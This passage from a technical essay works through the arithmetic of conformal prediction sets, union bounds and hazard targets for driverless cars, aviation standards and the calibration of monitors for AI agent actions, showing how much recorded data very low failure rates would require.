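One bad module can also enlarge the sets of all the others. Suppose the tracker confuses two pedestrians in 6% of runs, and its error is then ten times its scale. With a miss rate of 5%, the joint threshold q has to cover some of these runs, so it is at least about 10. The detector's and predictor's sets then also extend to ten times their scales, even if those modules never make such errors. Under the Bonferroni split, only the tracker's sets would grow this much. Giving the tracker a larger scale makes the other modules' sets smaller, but the team has to notice the problem on the set-aside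 runs first.

The joint score lowers the smallest usable miss rate for a whole run from K/(n + 1) to 1/(n + 1), but this minimum still depends on n, the number of recorded runs. With 1,500 recorded runs, a team can't guarantee that fewer than 1 in 1,501 runs will contain a miss, however accurate the modules are.

### When the union bound is still needed

If three suppliers each calibrate a module on data they don't share, nobody can compute the largest error across all three modules for any run. The union bound is then the only general way to combine the guarantees. The same applies when a team adds a module to a system it has already calibrated, or when one module's data come from a laboratory and another's from the road. An audit of the finished chain can sometimes prove a lower risk, as Zhenpeng Li's experiments showed, but it requires joint recordings, which are missing in all these cases.

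The two methods can also be combined. Each of the three suppliers can calibrate one joint score over all 60 steps of a run at a miss rate of 5%/3, and the car's designer adds the three rates. The total is still 5% if the merged sets carry each module's uncertainty to the next. Each supplier then needs only 59 recorded runs to get finite sets, compared with 3,599 if the 5% were split over all 180 sets. The union bound counts three events instead of 180, and the clustering of misses over time no longer inflates the total.

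## Summed miss rates against hazard targets

The experiments described so far accept a miss in 5%, 10% or 25% of runs. Engineers who approve aircraft and cars use hazard targets, the highest acceptable rates of a dangerous event, usually stated per hour. These targets lie between one in ten million and one in a billion. The CARLA team accepted a failure probability of 5% for a 30-second run. An hour contains 120 such runs, so the union bound for the hour is 120 × 0.05 = 6.

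### What the targets count

*AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on airliner systems, classes a failure condition as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. Each such condition must have an average probability per flight hour on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less. This average is the number of times the condition is expected to occur over the life of all airplanes of one type, divided by the total hours those airplanes will fly. If 1,000 airplanes each fly 60,000 hours, a condition exactly at the limit occurs 0.06 times on average. A condition that meets the limit is still unacceptable if a single failure can cause it, however unlikely that failure is.

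The 10⁻⁹ limit applies to each failure condition separately. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, a 2024 paper on testing image classifiers, gives 10⁻⁷ per flight hour as the figure for the whole aircraft. Regulators originally got from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ with a Bonferroni split, assuming that an airplane has about 100 catastrophic failure conditions and dividing the total equally among them.

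The car electronics standard ISO 26262 grades safety functions from A to D, with D for the most dangerous failures. The chip maker Texas Instruments (2020) lists the standard's limits as 100 FIT (failures in time) for grades B and C and 10 FIT for grade D. One FIT is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour (In Compliance Magazine), so the grade D limit is 10⁻⁸ per hour. The chip maker Infineon labels these values a "possible source for derivation", which leaves room for manufacturers to derive their own targets.

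These limits cover random hardware failures, such as a transistor wearing out, and not a detector overlooking a pedestrian. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that software failures are systematic, meaning that they come from the design and can be removed only by changing it. The paper argues that failure rates in the hardware sense do not carry over to software, and still less to machine-learning models. A conformal miss rate differs from a hardware failure rate because the randomness lies in which scenes the car meets, while the model may respond to a given scene the same way every time. For perception errors, 10⁻⁸ is therefore only a reference point.

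A footnote in the EU's 2022 rules on driverless vehicles gives an "indicative" criterion of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A manufacturer may use another metric if it can show that its vehicles pose no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. The EU's small-series scheme allows at most 1,500 vehicles of one type to be registered each year. If 1,500 vehicles each operated for 3,000 hours a year and just met the criterion, they would cause an average of 0.45 deaths a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds requirements for automated valet parking, as a first step towards lifting the cap, and leaves the footnote unchanged.

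In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. The systems must drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft set no "objective and quantitative performance requirements", according to the law firm Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the adopted rules rely on a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. A manufacturer could include a conformal bound in that evidence, but it would have to justify the hazard target as well as the bound.

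| System | Limit per hour | What the limit counts |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner | On the order of 10⁻⁹ | Each catastrophic failure condition |
| Car electronics, grade D | 10⁻⁸ | Random hardware failures that defeat a safety function |
| Driverless vehicle, EU | 10⁻⁷ (indicative) | Fatalities in all situations together |
| Driverless vehicle, UN | No number in the draft | Performance against a competent human driver |

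### One hour of driving

Suppose a car tracks one pedestrian at a time throughout an hour of city driving. Its detector, tracker and motion predictor each return one prediction set per step, at ten steps a second. Together they return 3 × 10 × 3,600 = 108,000 sets in the hour.

If each set has a miss rate of 0.001, the sum grows by 0.03 every second and passes 1 after about 33 seconds. By the end of the hour it is 108. A miss rate of 0.001 is stricter than the rates used in most of the experiments above, and it needs only 999 calibration runs.

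To hold the sum for the hour to 0.05, the team must give each set a miss rate of about one in 2.2 million. By the K/α − 1 rule, that takes about 2.2 million calibration runs. If each run lasts an hour, the runs total 246 years of continuous driving. The next table extends the calculation to the hazard targets, treating every miss as a dangerous event.

| Limit on the chance of a miss per hour | Hour-long runs for an equal split | Hour-long runs for a joint score |
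|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.2 million | 19 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 trillion | 10 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 11 trillion | 100 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 108 trillion | 1 billion |

The joint score removes the factor of 108,000, but at 10⁻⁸ it still needs 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would take more than 11 years to collect them. The threshold would then be the largest scaled error in all of those hours, and every disc would have to allow for it.

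Shorter recordings reduce the total recording time for the split but not for the joint score. Suppose the team records separate half-minutes of driving, each representative of a random half-minute on the road. The split still needs 2.2 million cases for a total of 0.05 per hour, but they now take 18,000 hours to record instead of 2.2 million. For the joint score, the union bound has to add the miss rates of the 120 half-minutes in an hour, so each gets 1/120 of the hourly target. The team therefore needs 120 times as many recordings, each 1/120 as long. For a target of h per hour, the joint score takes about 1/h hours of recording whatever length the team chooses.

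### When the sum passes 1

A sum of 108 is useless as a bound on a probability, but the sum of the miss probabilities is also the expected number of misses. With valid miss rates of 0.001, the car therefore averages at most 108 misses an hour over many hours.

That average does not determine what fraction of hours pass without a miss. Suppose every set misses with probability exactly 0.001. If misses are independent, the chance of an hour without any is 0.999 to the power of 108,000, or about 10⁻⁴⁷. If all 108,000 sets miss together in one hour out of 1,000 and none miss in the other 999, then 99.9% of hours have no miss. The average is 108 misses per hour in both cases. Real driving, where misses cluster, lies between them.

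The average limits how often hours with many misses occur. If more than 10% of hours had at least 1,080 misses, those hours alone would raise the average above 108, so at most 10% of hours can have that many. This limit is useful for a system that can tolerate some misses and fails only after a large number. The average also limits the expected harm per hour to at most 108 times the highest average harm from a miss. For a car near pedestrians, that harm depends on how likely each miss is to injure someone.

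### From a miss to harm

Let pᵢ be the probability that the i-th set misses, and let hᵢ be the probability that someone comes to harm during the hour, given that it does. A harmful hour contains either no miss or at least one, so

P(harm in the hour) ≤ p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + p_K h_K + P(harm without any miss).

This again applies the union bound, now to the events "set i misses and harm follows". The bound overstates the risk when misses cluster, because one collision during a miss that lasts 40 steps is counted in 40 terms.

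If harm never occurs without a miss, the summed harm probability stays within the target as long as the average harm probability per miss is at most the target divided by the expected number of misses.

| Expected misses per hour | Target 10⁻⁷ | Target 10⁻⁸ | Target 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 1 in 1.1 billion | 1 in 11 billion | 1 in 108 billion |
| 0.05 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 50 million |

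Most misses are harmless, but meeting a hazard target of 10⁻⁸ collisions per hour still takes a long chain of safeguards. Suppose the car is close enough to the pedestrian to matter in 1% of misses, she is on the car's side of her disc in a quarter of those, and the emergency brake then fails to prevent the collision once in 1,000 times. A miss therefore leads to a collision 2.5 times in a million. At 108 misses an hour, the collision rate is 27,000 times the target, and at 0.05 misses an hour it is still 12.5 times the target. Multiplying the rates is also valid only if each one is conditional on the earlier steps. An emergency brake that works 99.9% of the time on a test track may do worse in the scenes where the forecast was wrong.

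Conformal calibration bounds pᵢ but not hᵢ, and hᵢ can rise as pᵢ falls. For example, if the forecast error exceeds x metres with probability (0.1/x)³, a heavy-tailed power law, a miss rate of 0.001 gives a disc of radius 1 metre. If the planner keeps the car 0.5 metres outside the disc, the pedestrian reaches the car's position only when the error exceeds 1.5 metres, which happens in 30% of misses. Lowering the miss rate to one in 2.2 million increases the radius to about 13 metres, and 89% of misses then exceed the extra half metre. Misses become 2,160 times rarer, but errors large enough to reach the car become only about 720 times rarer.

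The summed miss rate does not count harm that occurs without a miss. The brakes may fail, another driver may hit the car, the perception system may never report an obstacle, or the planner may find no permissible path and take a risky one. If the combined rate of harm from these causes exceeds the target, enlarging the prediction sets cannot make the car safe enough.

Measuring hᵢ on the road takes as much driving as measuring the harm directly. To show with 95% confidence that an event has probability below h, a team needs about 3/h independent trials in which the event never occurs. At 0.05 misses an hour and a target of 10⁻⁸ harms an hour, at most one miss in 5 million may lead to harm, so the team has to observe 15 million harmless misses. This takes 300 million hours. At 108 misses an hour, the team needs 32 billion harmless misses, which takes just as long. Directly testing for a harm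 rate below 10⁻⁸ an hour also takes 300 million hours. In practice the team needs even more driving, because clustered misses are not independent trials.

Separating misses from harm saves effort only if the team can study misses outside road tests. In simulation, it can insert forecast errors deliberately and count the resulting collisions. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes a similar approach in its guidance on the EU's driverless-vehicle rules. Developers run many variations of each traffic scenario, include realistic sensor faults, and weight the results by how often each scenario occurs on the road. The Centre notes that simulation takes a fraction of the time and effort of road tests. But the results are only as good as the scenarios, weights and sensor-fault models. The team then needs evidence that the simulator is accurate, and little exists for the most severe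 crashes because they are rare.

The JRC also warns that "simply adding residual risks up" can lead to wrong conclusions, and links this to the unusual conditions in which such risks arise. The addition is sound, but a team has little data on the conditions that matter most, so the terms it adds may be far too low.

### What road tests can show

In 1993, long before conformal methods reached robotics, two papers argued against testing for very low failure rates. One of them, Ricky Butler and George Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software that must fail less than about once in ten million hours. A system with a constant failure rate λ runs for t hours without failure with probability exp(−λt). At a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, this probability falls to 5% only after 3 billion hours. To be 95% confident that the rate is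 lower, a tester would therefore have to run 1,000 copies for about 340 years without a failure.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, considers a system that has run for n hours without failure. If the tester starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible, the system has only a 50% chance of running for another n hours without failure, and its chance of failing in the next hour is 1/(n + 1). Conformal prediction doesn't assume a prior or a constant failure rate, but with n recorded hours, the smallest miss rate that a joint conformal score can guarantee for the next hour is also 1/(n + 1). The two figures describe different events, since a conformal miss is not the same as a system failure.

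*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* gives the example of a classifier that fails once in 10⁸ images, which is unusable in a car that tolerates one failure in 10⁹. At ten images a second, the classifier would fail about every 2,800 hours. To reach 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, it could fail only once every 3.6 trillion images.

For aviation's 10⁻⁹ target, the FAA accepts development assurance instead of exhaustive testing, which it acknowledges may be impossible or impractical for complex systems. Development assurance is a planned process for finding and correcting errors in requirements, design and implementation. The FAA also treats the calculated probability as only part of the case, since a purely quantitative analysis is generally insufficient.

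### Priors, layers and smaller claims

An assessor can claim more from the same test by using other evidence about the system, such as a simple design or a careful development process. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues set out in 2011, requires only a partial belief from the assessor and assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that a system has no fault that could cause the hazard. For the remaining 10%, the most dangerous failure rate is roughly 1/n, which is high enough to cause harm soon but low enough that a test of n hours could miss it. After n hours without failure, the chance of failure in the next hour is then at most about 0.039/n. Supporting a claim of 10⁻⁸ per hour takes 3.9 million failure-free hours, compared with 100 million under Littlewood and Strigini's assumption.

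The saving comes entirely from the 90% confidence that there is no fault. That confidence may be reasonable for a short program that cuts the power when a sensor trips, but it is hard to justify for a neural network that makes errors every day. The engineer can replace "no fault" with "a failure rate below 10⁻⁹", but then needs an argument for 90% confidence in that rate, which conformal calibration can't provide.

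A more common answer is to design the car so that harm requires several failures. The JRC describes how a manufacturer can divide a target among separate weaknesses if harm requires all of them at once and the architecture makes them statistically independent to a certain degree. Suppose a car has two protective layers, each of which fails in one of 10,000 dangerous encounters. If the layers fail independently, both fail in one of 100 million. Testing each layer's failure rate separately takes only about 30,000 encounters without failure. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses this kind of redundancy, with a voter that needs two of three inputs to agree.

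But multiplying the miss rates is valid only if the two layers fail independently. If their failures have a correlation of 0.30, the average in Li's experiments, both fail in about one of 33,000 encounters, 3,000 times as often as they would if they were independent. Only testing the layers together can rule out such a correlation, and proving a joint rate of 10⁻⁸ directly takes 300 million encounters. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to running several separately written programs and taking a vote. The FAA treats a set of failures as a single failure if the applicant can't show that they are independent, and no single failure may be catastrophic.

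Independence is easier to defend between unlike parts, such as a perception network and a mechanical bumper switch. The conformal guarantee for one part can then be modest. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* reproduces the four safety integrity levels for industrial equipment, which set separate failure limits for parts in continuous use and parts that act only occasionally.

| Level | Failures per use, occasional use | Failures per hour, continuous use |
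|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁵ |

The limits per use are achievable. A joint score over everything a monitor does during one use needs 99 recorded uses for a miss rate of 10⁻² and 999 for 10⁻³. These rates are averages over calibration sets. To be 99% confident that the deployed monitor's own miss rate is at most 10⁻³, a team needs about 4,600 recorded uses. If the car needs the monitor once in 10,000 hours and the monitor then fails once in 1,000 uses, the two together fail once in 10 million hours. These figures hold only if the calibration uses resemble the emergencies in which the car needs the monitor, and emergencies are hard to record.

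A shorter mission makes the sum smaller, but this helps only if the target is per mission. With a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the limit for a five-minute parking manoeuvre is about one in 120 million manoeuvres. A joint score then needs 120 million recorded manoeuvres, or 10 million hours, the same number of hours as for a long drive. A warehouse robot with soft bumpers may have a target such as one bump in 1,000 trips. For a joint score over a whole trip, 999 recorded trips are enough, or 2,999 if three suppliers share the budget equally and each calibrate their own joint score.

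### An AI agent with thousands of actions

The same arithmetic applies to a software agent that acts through other programs, with actions in place of time steps. Suppose an agent takes 5,000 actions in a task and a conformal classifier checks each one, returning a set of labels such as "harmless", "needs approval" and "forbidden". At a miss rate of 0.001 per action, the sum over actions passes 1 after 1,000 actions and reaches 5 by the end of the task. Splitting a 5% budget equally across actions requires 99,999 recorded tasks with a known correct label for every action. A joint score requires 19 tasks, which is still 95,000 labelled actions.

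Suppose the operator accepts one destructive action in 10,000 tasks. With five expected misses per task, at most one miss in 50,000 can lead to a destructive action. With a joint score at 1%, calibrated on 99 tasks, up to one in 100 of the tasks that contain a miss can end in a destructive action. A backup system or a human approval step might plausibly achieve that. One destructive action in 10,000 tasks would still be a generous limit for a widely used agent, because at 1,000 tasks a day it allows one every ten days on average.

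Li's conformal bound for the two-stage intrusion detector from earlier sections limits the chance of any miss to 10%. The limit applies to one traffic record passing through both stages, not to a whole day. If the detector handled 10,000 records a day, the bound would allow an average of 1,000 with a miss. At the average rate Li observed, 7.3%, there would be about 730. Neither number is enough to work out how often a day would pass without a miss.

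Li also separates misses from escalations, the cases that the agent defers to a human analyst. The operator can count escalations as they happen, but can't identify misses without knowing the true labels. The miss rate can be low while the escalation rate is high, and a confident wrong answer is a miss without an escalation. Li does not calculate the escalation rate.

Harm also depends on which records the agent gets wrong. If the first stage labels an attack as normal traffic, the second stage cannot identify it, whereas a false alarm mostly wastes an analyst's time. A limit on the overall miss rate counts both errors equally, so an agent could meet it while missing a large share of attacks if attacks are rare. If 1% of records are attacks, missing all of them adds only one percentage point to the miss rate. Calibrating separately on attacks would prevent this, but it requires enough recorded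 attacks, and those records can become unrepresentative when attackers change their methods.
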